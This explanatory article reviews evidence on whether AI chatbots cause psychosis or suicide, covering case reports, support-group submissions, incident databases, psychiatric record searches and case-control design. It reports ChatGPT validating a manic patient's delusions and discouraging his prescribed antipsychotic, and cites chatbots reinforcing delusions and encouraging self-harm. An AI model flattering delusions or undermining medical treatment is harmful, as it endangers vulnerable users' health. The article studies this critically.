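*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose illness had a much more obvious cause. He was a man in his thirties in London with no psychiatric history, and he had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became manic and talked at length with GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

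He later gave his doctors a transcript. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

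Doctors detained him in hospital, where he accepted olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and the delusions faded. He later stopped olanzapine against advice but kept improving, and the psychosis did not return while he avoided psychedelics and limited his use of chatbots. In this case too, the effect of stopping ChatGPT can't be separated from the effect of stopping psychedelics. Shah and Morrin think the psychedelics are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

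However, there is a fairly good case that ChatGPT led him to refuse a particular medicine on a particular day, whether or not it made him manic. The advice is in the transcript, he did what it said, and he linked the two himself. Manic patients often refuse medication without any prompting, so he might have refused anyway, but far fewer steps lie between the message and the refusal than between ChatGPT and the mania. A chatbot that has no part in starting an illness could still do harm by delaying its treatment.

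The patient also informally tested a different language model with the same prompt, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. Repeating a prompt on another model, or on an older version of the same one, can show what the user might have read, but not whether he would have taken the olanzapine after a different reply.

### What one case can settle

A good case report can establish whether the chatbot conversation came before the crisis. It can document what the chatbot wrote, which matters because memories of a psychotic episode are unreliable and both sides in a lawsuit have reasons to quote selectively. It can also show a plausible route to harm, such as a sleepless night of encouragement or advice to refuse a drug, which researchers can look for across many logs and patients.

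A single case can sometimes come close to proving causation. Before Ms. A's case, the only published report that Pierre and colleagues knew of concerned a person who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Hardly anyone takes bromide now, so the baseline risk of bromide poisoning was close to zero. If the chatbot did suggest taking it, the person very likely would not have been poisoned otherwise.

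Even without a chatbot, the risk to Adam Raine and Ms. A was not close to zero. Some teenagers with recurring suicidal thoughts die without ever using a chatbot, and some people who take stimulants and lose two nights' sleep become psychotic. Even complete transcripts cannot show how often this happens. Estimating it requires following similar people who did not use a chatbot, including those who stayed well.

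## 185 reports gathered by a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, runs a website where people can report that a chatbot has harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. The group removed identifying details from the forms it received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, then passed the forms to King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 185 usable reports. In 95, people wrote about themselves, and the other 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others.

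Two raters with clinical experience coded each report for delusions, lost sleep, hospital admission and dozens of other features, and a third settled their disagreements. About two-thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT. The raters found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In 50 of those, according to the writer, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35, and 47 people believed that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

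The researchers had no medical records or contact details, so they could not verify the reports. They call the work "preliminary signal detection" and say it does not show how common such harm is or what causes it. The head of the Human Line Project is one of the study's authors, and two other authors have received research funding from OpenAI for separate work.

### Where the raters and the witnesses disagree

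Coding a short personal account takes judgement, and the raters often differed. They gave the same answer about delusions in 70.8% of reports. Two people guessing would also agree some of the time, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 1 for death by suicide, but 0.52 for both delusions and whether the chatbot validated the person's beliefs, which is only moderate agreement.

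The raters agreed only weakly on whether the episode was the first presentation of a new mental illness, the item that bears most directly on pre-existing vulnerability. They agreed on 74.1% of reports, but would have agreed on about 60% by chance, so kappa was just 0.35. The final count of 83 first presentations (44.9%) therefore depends a good deal on the third rater's judgement.

The first-hand and second-hand accounts also differ sharply.

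| Feature coded as present | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First presentation of new illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest this is because people in the middle of a delusion often can't recognise it and so leave it out, and because relatives may write in mainly about the worst cases. The form may also have contributed, because relatives had to answer a multiple-choice question about whether the person had withdrawn from others. Only one relative described the chatbot encouraging harm, possibly because relatives who have not read the chats can't report what it wrote.

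The gap in earlier diagnoses is easier to explain, because the second-hand form did not ask about them. Eight writers mentioned one anyway. The study's overall figure of 32.4% with a previous mental illness combines these eight with the 52 people who reported a diagnosis of their own, so it does not show that the other two-thirds had been well. The 54.7% among first-hand reports is the better estimate. The count of 83 new illnesses is also less reliable because of the missing question, since 53 of them come from second-hand accounts.

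### Why the share with a diagnosis doesn't show who is at risk

The 54.7% figure is weak evidence that people with a diagnosis are in more danger from assistants unless we know what share of all users have a diagnosis. If that share were also 54.7%, people with a diagnosis would be no more common among the reports than among users generally.

Even if the share of vulnerable people among users were known, there would still be no unexposed group for comparison. People with a psychiatric diagnosis are more likely to become psychotic or suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot, so they will be over-represented among harmed users even if the chatbot does nothing. Their share of the cases would be nearly the same for a harmless product as for one that is especially dangerous to them. In the worked example, 60 of the 87 heavy users who came to harm were vulnerable, which is 69%. If heavy use had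 no effect, there would have been 58 cases, 40 of them vulnerable, which is also 69%. If heavy use doubled the risk for vulnerable users and still raised everyone else's by half, the share would be 80 out of 107, or 75%.

Self-selection can change the percentage far more than this. Suppose, still in the invented population, that one in three harmed people with no known vulnerability send in a report, because the illness came as a shock and the family wants an explanation. Suppose only one in ten of those with a known vulnerability do, because everyone around them blames the old illness. The support group would receive 9 reports from the first group and 6 from the second, and the vulnerable share would be 40% instead of 69%. Self-selection could equally raise the vulnerable share, if people already in treatment are more used to describing their symptoms.

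Nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Someone who still believes the delusion has no reason to report it, and a family that never sees the conversations won't connect a death with a chatbot. Publicity also affects how many reports arrive and when, which makes the clustering of reported onsets in mid-2025 harder to interpret.

### How a news story becomes an incident

Most other collections of cases come from the news. Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the event belongs there. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to apply the but-for test to what published sources report. Editors don't need to find that the system was the main cause. The database records allegations without ruling on them, so its titles often use "allegedly" and "reportedly". *Lessons for Editors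 of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 entries, treats uncertainty in such records as unavoidable.

The AI Incident Database's editors attach later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing entry. In the database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* listing, Adam Raine's death is one incident with eight reports. This prevents most duplicates, but the incidents can't be added up because they differ so much in scale. One covers OpenAI's estimates that hundreds of thousands of users are in crisis each week, and another covers a collection of at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors.

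The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then classify each group, and each article in it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If articles in a group receive different classifications, the monitor uses the most common one. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to record later ones as separate events.

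Adam Raine's death, for example, led to *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (August 2025), *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (November 2025), and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (April 2026). *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), which came between the first two, is about the parents of two teenagers, one of whom had used ChatGPT. Anyone counting entries would see what looks like a steady run of separate deaths.

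The monitor also publishes a machine-written reason for each classification, often with an outright claim of causation. The April reason was that ChatGPT's use "directly led to severe harm (suicide)". Most of the articles in the November entry were about OpenAI denying that ChatGPT had led to a suicide, though one was about retailers' holiday advertising. For one article about the denial, the generated reason was that the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the death. For others about the same court filing, the reason was that ChatGPT had directly led to it, and the entry's classification followed the majority.

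The OECD also records research as incidents. Its entry *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) describes a test on simulated users as "a documented case of harm", although no real patients were involved. Another entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), is based on an analysis of 19 people's chat logs. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, which covers a study of Danish psychiatric records, justifies its label by saying that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Aarhus University's announcement of the same study, *New research*, claims only that chatbot use "seemed to have had negative consequences" for 38 patients. The OECD says that it doesn't verify the articles and that the entries are not its official views.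 But a researcher who used the labels as data would be treating a language model's reading of the news as a finding about cause.

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News by hand and found 71 articles about 36 cases. They gave each case an identifier to recognise duplicates, but calculated their percentages over articles. Their main result is that suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a coded outcome. This is a count of articles rather than deaths, so a death covered by many newspapers is counted many times. Of the articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This difference shows which cases newspapers choose to cover, not who is more likely to die.

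Journalists were fairly careful with causal words. They most often wrote "alleged", and used "caused" in only 5 of 61 articles. But they rarely mentioned other explanations, which appeared in just 4 of the 71 articles. Only 12 articles (17%) explicitly reported a history of mental illness, compared with 54.7% of people who wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves, and 38 gave no clear information. Lawsuits drive much of the coverage. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues had data on legal action, 42 mentioned a suit. Lawsuits give reporters a ready-made story and transcripts, but only families who already blame the chatbot file them.

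### Two thousand deaths a week by coincidence

These collections all consist of people who used a chatbot and then came to harm. For suicide, we can roughly estimate how often this would happen by coincidence.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page reports more than 720,000 suicides worldwide a year, or about 14,000 a week. OpenAI said in its DevDay 2026 Recap in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world's population. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and its users were otherwise like everyone else, about 15% of those 14,000 people, or 2,100, would be ChatGPT users. Altman's estimate of 1,500 a week, reported by Fortune, came from the same calculation with a share of 10%. He was speaking of people who may have talked to ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, but the calculation also includes users who never discussed suicide with it.

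The calculation assumes that users have the same underlying risk as other people, which can't be quite right. WHO reports that 73% of suicides in 2021 were in low- and middle-income countries. If ChatGPT is less popular there, the true number is lower. But the world's population includes young children, who hardly ever die by suicide and seldom have accounts, so the share of users among people old enough to be at risk is above 15%. This pushes the number up. The calculation also assumes that people keep using ChatGPT until the week they die, but someone in a crisis may stop or use it far more. The death count is old, since Dawn's *More than one in every 100 deaths globally is due to suicide* (2025) gives 727,000 for 2021, the latest year then available. The real number could easily be 1,000 or 3,000 a week.

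This figure is calculated on the assumption that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT is either harmful or harmless. If using ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 5%, there would be about 105 extra deaths a week, or nearly 5,500 a year, but nobody could detect them in a total that is uncertain by a thousand in either direction. A 5% reduction in risk would prevent the same number of deaths and would be just as hard to detect. Coincidence also doesn't explain what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine.

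The calculation does show how little can be learned from the number of reports. Even at 1,500 suicides a week, some 38,000 ChatGPT users would have died by suicide in the roughly 26 weeks that the Human Line Project collected forms, and the group received four reports of a suicide. Because so few of these deaths are reported to the group, the four reports can't show whether deaths caused by assistants are common or rare.

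### Asking people about their friends

One way to get a denominator is to ask many people how many cases they know of. Scott Alexander tried this in 2025 with a survey of Astral Codex Ten readers. He invited them to take it in *Open Thread 395* without telling them the subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond.

Alexander asked respondents whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% said yes. He assumed that family and co-workers came to 50 people on average, so the 4,156 respondents had 150 contacts each, or 623,400 in total. They reported 77 cases, about 1 in 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. Six of the 60 cases he could classify involved someone who became fully psychotic with no known risk factor, so he estimated the rate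 of such cases at a tenth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but with only six cases, chance alone could put the strict rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 240,000. Alexander tested the method by also asking how many contacts had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%, which suggests that 150 contacts is a reasonable guess. But people who know a friend's name may not know about that friend's psychosis. Epidemiologists call this approach the network scale-up method, and it tends to undercount conditions that people hide.

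He also treated the 77 cases as one year's worth, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year. ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rates would be half as high.

The survey has no unexposed group, because respondents reported only illnesses that they connected with AI. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people become psychotic for the first time each year. If 15% of them were weekly ChatGPT users, nearly 4 in 100,000 people would have a first episode while using it even if it had no effect. Alexander's strict rate is lower, at 1 in 100,000, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because the strict rate excludes anyone with a known risk factor. Coincidence could still account for all six cases. Alexander meant the survey only as an order-of-magnitude estimate where none existed, and it is useful as one.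 Its results make it unlikely that noticeable AI psychosis was affecting one person in a hundred in 2025, at least among people his readers knew.

### What a drug-safety agency would do

Drug regulators have worked with reports like these for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers tell them about suspected side effects. The regulators, too, receive an unknown fraction of the cases and don't know exactly how many people took the drug. They look for signals, meaning combinations of a drug and a reaction that are reported often enough to deserve investigation.

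The usual technique is disproportionality analysis, which uses reports about other drugs as a substitute for the missing denominator. For example, if 40 of the 1,000 reports about one drug mention psychosis (4%), and 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs do (1%), the proportional reporting ratio is 4. A common rule flags a drug when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. Experts then read the individual reports, and if the signal still looks real, researchers study patients who did and didn't take the drug.

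The ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of psychosis, because news coverage can raise the ratio by prompting people to report one reaction to one drug. The ratio can also reflect the reason people took the drug. Reports about antidepressants often mention suicide because people with depression are at risk of suicide, and reports about companion chatbots would often mention loneliness for much the same reason.

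Nobody could run this analysis on the Human Line reports alone. Everyone who filled in the form was reporting harm to mental health from a chatbot, so the reports include no other complaints or products for comparison. It might be possible to compare chatbots with one another, for instance on the share of reports that involve delusions, but only 15 reports concerned Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and Morrin and colleagues think ChatGPT's predominance may simply reflect its market share. The second-hand form had a question about the platform but none about the model, and ChatGPT has run on many models.

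An equivalent system for assistants would have to accept every kind of complaint, from wrong homework answers to suicide attempts, and cover search engines, social media and games as well as chatbots. Everyone who reported a case, including relatives, would need to answer the same questions about earlier illness, medication, drug use and sleep, and say which model was used, when it was used and when symptoms began. Staff would have to merge duplicate reports and, with permission, keep the transcripts.

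Someone would also have to be obliged to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdogs send in what they find. It found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, and both relied on citizen reporting. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, must pass on the serious side effects they hear about. AI companies are similarly placed to learn of harm, since they receive complaints and hold the conversations. They also know how many people of each age and country use each model. Unless they share those numbers, a jump in reports after a new release could mean that the model is worse, that more people are using it or that it has been in the news.

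## Psychiatric records in Denmark and Nashville

Unlike support groups, hospitals have a record of how many patients they treat, and their staff write notes on every patient whether or not a chatbot comes up. Two research teams have searched such notes for signs that chatbots made patients worse.

### What Danish clinicians wrote down

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than 10 million notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, notes that they got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT.

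The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, and an eating disorder in 5. In the rest, it was mania, compulsions, anxiety or another problem, each in fewer than five patients.

The criteria were broad enough to include patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, as well as those in whom a chatbot had contributed to a delusion. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them might otherwise have believed that a neighbour was.

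The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. Helpful use is less likely than harmful use to be recorded, so comparing these 32 patients with the 38 who had apparent harms does not show the balance of harm and good.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

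Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched their records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues began with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They searched the notes for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and discarded accidental matches.

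That left 73 patients. The raters put 28 of them under "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use.

| | AI psychosis (28) | Neutral use (17) | AI only as a theme (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
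| In a first psychotic episode | 60.7% | 17.6% | 28.5% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89.3% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Earlier suicide attempt | 17.9% | 41.2% | 32.1% |

The raters also labelled the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis, using a scheme that the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues published. They called it an "amplifier" in 18 cases, where it had validated the distorted ideas of someone who already had symptoms. In 6 cases they called it an "object", because the delusions were about the AI. They called it a "catalyst", which brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only 3. One case fitted no label. The raters did not label any chatbot a "coauthor", which develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, possibly because a clinician's note rarely contains enough of the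 conversation to show this.

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712. Bergson and colleagues describe this rate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but the denominator is everyone who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. If, hypothetically, 5% of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 0.26%. The researchers also say their rate "converges with" OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though the two measure different things in different populations.

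### Most users are invisible

Only 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, but actual use must have been far more common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys included only chatbot users and hardly any included patients. If just 10% of the Danish patients used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, and 98% of them would have no note mentioning it.

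Clinicians in the Danish region did not routinely ask about chatbots, and many patients don't mention using them unless asked. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey that also covered young adults, 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* included 42 psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health and had ever been in treatment. Thirty-five of them had not told their therapist, but half of the 42 had finished treatment, perhaps before they first used a chatbot.

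Whether a case is recorded also depends on how attentive the clinician is. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. A Vanderbilt psychologist had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. If all seven are among Vanderbilt's 28, one clinician supplied a quarter of the cases. The two impressions are compatible, since 28 cases in 40 months is less than one a month across a large medical center, and a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none.

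The Danish notes mentioned chatbots more and more often, and Østergaard thinks part of the increase is due to staff learning more about the technology. In Aarhus University's announcement, he called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the records miss many cases. But they also miss many users who came to no harm, and many whom a chatbot helped, so the number of missed cases doesn't show the risk per user.

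### Why neither study gives an attributable fraction

Calculating an attributable fraction requires knowing the risk of getting worse among users and among similar non-users. Neither team knows how many users there were. They also don't know how many users got worse, because they counted only patients whose notes suggested a link with the chatbot, which leaves out users who relapsed without telling anyone about the chatbot.

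Neither study has a group of non-users. Patients whose notes don't mention a chatbot can't serve as that group, because they include users whom nobody asked about chatbots.

An invented example shows what could happen if a researcher used them anyway. A clinic has 10,000 patients, 3,000 of whom use a chatbot. The chatbot has no effect, so 5% of users and 5% of non-users relapse. Clinicians look for explanations when a patient relapses, so they record chatbot use for 20% of the users who relapse but only 2% of the users who stay well.

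| | Patients | Relapses | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual users | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Actual non-users | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| Chatbot use in the notes | 87 | 30 | 34.5% |
| No chatbot use in the notes | 9,913 | 470 | 4.7% |

The true risk ratio is 1, but the ratio in the records is 7.3, which would give an attributable fraction of 86%. The entire excess comes from ascertainment bias, which could equally lower the ratio.

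The label "AI psychosis" creates another difficulty. Bergson and colleagues define it as "psychosis-worsening chatbot use". To apply that definition, a rater must judge that the patient would have been less ill without the chatbot, which is what a study of causes would have to find out. The chatbot therefore made all 28 patients worse by definition, and there is no way to tell from the count whether raters mistook a coincidence for an effect. Olsen and colleagues used a weaker test, whether the chatbot "potentially contributes" to the symptoms, so an unknown number of their 38 cases may be coincidences.

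Both teams acknowledge most of this. The Danish researchers say that nobody knows what would have happened to their patients without a chatbot, that staff did not ask about chatbots systematically, and that they searched for only one product by name. They say their results can't be read as a rate of harm. The limitations Bergson and colleagues list include ascertainment bias, the use of a single hospital, and a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. They also say their design can't establish causation, although 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o. They were less cautious in their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, where they called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon".

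### Are first-episode patients more vulnerable?

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of the illness may make people particularly vulnerable. One of them, Julia Sheffield, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences.

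That explanation is plausible, but it is also consistent with reverse causation, because people who badly want answers will question a chatbot for hours whether or not the replies harm them.

The comparison is weak evidence for special vulnerability. It covers only patients whose notes mention AI, so it doesn't compare users with non-users. Psychiatrists also have different reasons to mention AI in the notes of new and long-standing patients. A psychiatrist meeting someone in a first episode takes a full history and wants to know what triggered the illness. A patient who has had schizophrenia for 15 years already has an explanation in his records, and he has many more appointments at which he might mention a harmless use of ChatGPT, such as getting a recipe.

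In another invented example, 1,000 patients with psychosis use chatbots, 200 in a first episode and 800 with an established illness. Chatbots worsen the psychosis of 10% of each group, which is 20 first-episode patients and 80 others. If clinicians notice and record 60% of the first-episode cases but only 10% of the rest, the notes will contain 12 first-episode cases and 8 others. First-episode patients would then make up 60% of the recorded cases, almost exactly the share at Vanderbilt, even though they were no more vulnerable than the others.

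For this explanation to hold, clinicians would have to be six times as likely to record the link in a new patient. But the real gap may be smaller than it looks. The odds of being in a first episode were 7.2 times as high in the AI psychosis group as among neutral users, and because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 1.7 to 31. A modest difference in how clinicians ask questions could account for the lower end of that range.

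Age may explain part of the contrast between the patients with AI psychosis and those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. The patients with AI psychosis were nine years younger on average, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, notes that psychotic symptoms tend to emerge at the ages when people use generative AI most. Age can't explain the contrast with the neutral users, who were about the same age as the patients with AI psychosis.

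Patients with a "first episode" could also have a psychiatric history. Given the totals in the table, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had a history of psychiatric medication, and at least 5 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The raters called the chatbot a catalyst in only 3 cases, so for at least 14 of these 17 patients, they must have thought that symptoms were already present or that the chatbot had a different role.

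Bergson and colleagues defined a first episode as the first time a patient sought psychiatric care for psychotic symptoms, which can be long after the symptoms began. In an American screening study reported by the World Economic Forum (2023), psychosis had gone untreated for an average of 239 days at clinics that screened patients with a tablet and 262 days at clinics that didn't. A patient could therefore start using a chatbot six months after becoming psychotic and still count as a first-episode case at Vanderbilt.

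### Østergaard's case for caution

Østergaard thinks doctors should act without waiting for better studies. He told Aarhus University that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He reasons that chatbots tend to validate whatever the user believes, which is obviously dangerous for someone with a delusion. He wants clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use. He also wants governments to regulate chatbots, because companies currently decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough.

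His advice to patients seems reasonable even without an attributable fraction. A psychotic relapse can lead to the loss of a job or a home, the mechanism is plausible, and most people can cut back on late-night conversations with a chatbot without losing much. Asking patients about their use takes little effort and would also improve the records. But 32 patients in his own study used chatbots constructively, and a lonely patient who uses one for company may have no other company. These are reasons not to tell every psychiatric patient to stop.

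These notes are not enough to justify regulation, because the benefit of a rule depends on how much harm it would prevent. Østergaard says the benefits of chatbot therapy should be tested in controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other treatment. Claims about how much harm chatbots cause also need good comparisons.

Hamilton Morrin, who led the analysis of the Human Line reports, has registered another search of records, *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*. It will count mentions of chatbots in anonymised notes and review a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbots played a part. Unless clinicians there asked every patient about chatbots, it will have the same gaps as the earlier searches.

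### How a case-control study works

A case-control study would solve the main problem, because researchers would ask everyone about chatbots in the same way. They would recruit people having a first episode of psychosis (the cases) and people without psychosis from the same neighbourhoods (the controls), then ask both groups what they had been doing before the cases' symptoms began.

A case-control study starts with people who have already had a first episode. The alternative is to follow a large group of healthy people, but a study of 100,000 would find only about 25 first episodes a year.

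Because the researchers choose how many cases and controls to recruit, they can't calculate anyone's risk directly. They instead calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds of exposure among the controls. When an illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio (RR). The adjusted odds ratio can then replace RR in Mansournia and Altman's formula for the population attributable fraction, c × (1 − 1/RR), where c is the exposed share of the cases.

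### The precedent of cannabis

Psychiatrists have already done this for cannabis use, another common habit that some people blame for psychosis. In *The contribution of cannabis use*, Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues (2019) compared 901 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 controls at ten European sites and one in Brazil. Researchers regularly checked the local mental health services for new patients aged 18 to 64 and left out anyone whose symptoms came only from being intoxicated at the time. They found most controls through address lists and doctors' patient lists, and set quotas so that the controls resembled the local population in age, sex and ethnicity.

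Participants gave a detailed history of their drug use. The recruitment materials did not mention cannabis, because people who blamed it for their illness might be keener to take part or might remember more. Interviewers asked participants what they called the cannabis they smoked, not how potent it was, and the researchers looked up the usual potency of that type. They defined high potency as at least 10% THC, the main psychoactive ingredient.

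Of the patients, 29.5% had used cannabis daily, compared with 6.8% of the controls. The odds ratio was 6.2 after adjusting only for age, sex and ethnicity, and 3.2 after also adjusting for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs. With the lower ratio, the formula gives 0.295 × (1 − 1/3.2), or about 20%. Assuming that cannabis causes psychosis, about a fifth of the cases would not have occurred if nobody had used it daily.

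| Site | Daily users among controls | Daily users among patients | Adjusted odds ratio for daily use | Fraction attributable to daily use | Fraction attributable to high-potency cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 13.1% | 51.0% | 7.1 | 43.8% | 50.3% |
| London | 11.7% | 29.0% | 3.6 | 21.0% | 30.3% |
| Paris | 11.6% | 32.3% | 2.8 | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Madrid | 10.5% | 21.2% | 2.5 | 12.7% | 17.2% |
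| Bologna | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0 | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Puy de Dôme | 6.0% | 11.0% | 1.1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| All 11 sites | 6.8% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 20.4% | 12.2% |

The last two columns can't be added together, since many people used strong cannabis every day. The figures for single cities are also imprecise. Amsterdam had only 96 patients and 101 controls, and its 43.8% has a confidence interval from 34.0% to 69.1%. The odds ratios for daily use did not differ significantly between sites, so some of the variation in that column may be due to chance.

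The association with psychosis depended heavily on how cannabis use was defined. People who had ever used cannabis had 1.3 times the odds of psychosis, and the adjusted odds ratio for current users was 1.1, which is compatible with no effect. For daily users of high-potency cannabis, it was 4.8. Similarly, researchers who ask patients only whether they use ChatGPT could find almost no association even if talking to it all night is dangerous.

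Participation was voluntary, and the 1,130 patients who agreed were 41% of the new cases in the areas covered, according to *Childhood Adversities and Psychosis Across Populations*, which draws on the same project. Those who refused were older and more often women. Di Forti and colleagues tested how much this selection could distort the odds ratio for daily use and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their findings.

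### Which came first, and what runs in families

A case-control study can't settle causation by itself, and researchers have argued for decades about whether cannabis causes psychosis. One objection is that people in the early stages of psychosis smoke to relieve their symptoms, so the illness leads to the cannabis use. *Are cannabis-using and non-using patients different groups?* cites studies that recorded cannabis use first and then followed people over time. Among Swedish conscripts, those who had used cannabis were still more likely to develop psychosis more than five years later, a long time for an early illness to go undetected. Studies in New Zealand, the Netherlands and Britain also found that cannabis use preceded psychosis, although a comparison of siblings suggested a more complicated relationship.

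Another objection is that the same genes may raise both the risk of psychosis and the liking for cannabis. Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, tested this with 405 patients and 693 controls from the European study. They calculated a polygenic risk score for each person, which adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants linked to schizophrenia. People with higher scores were no more likely to use cannabis. The odds ratio for psychosis with daily use was 3.7 whether or not the researchers adjusted for the score.

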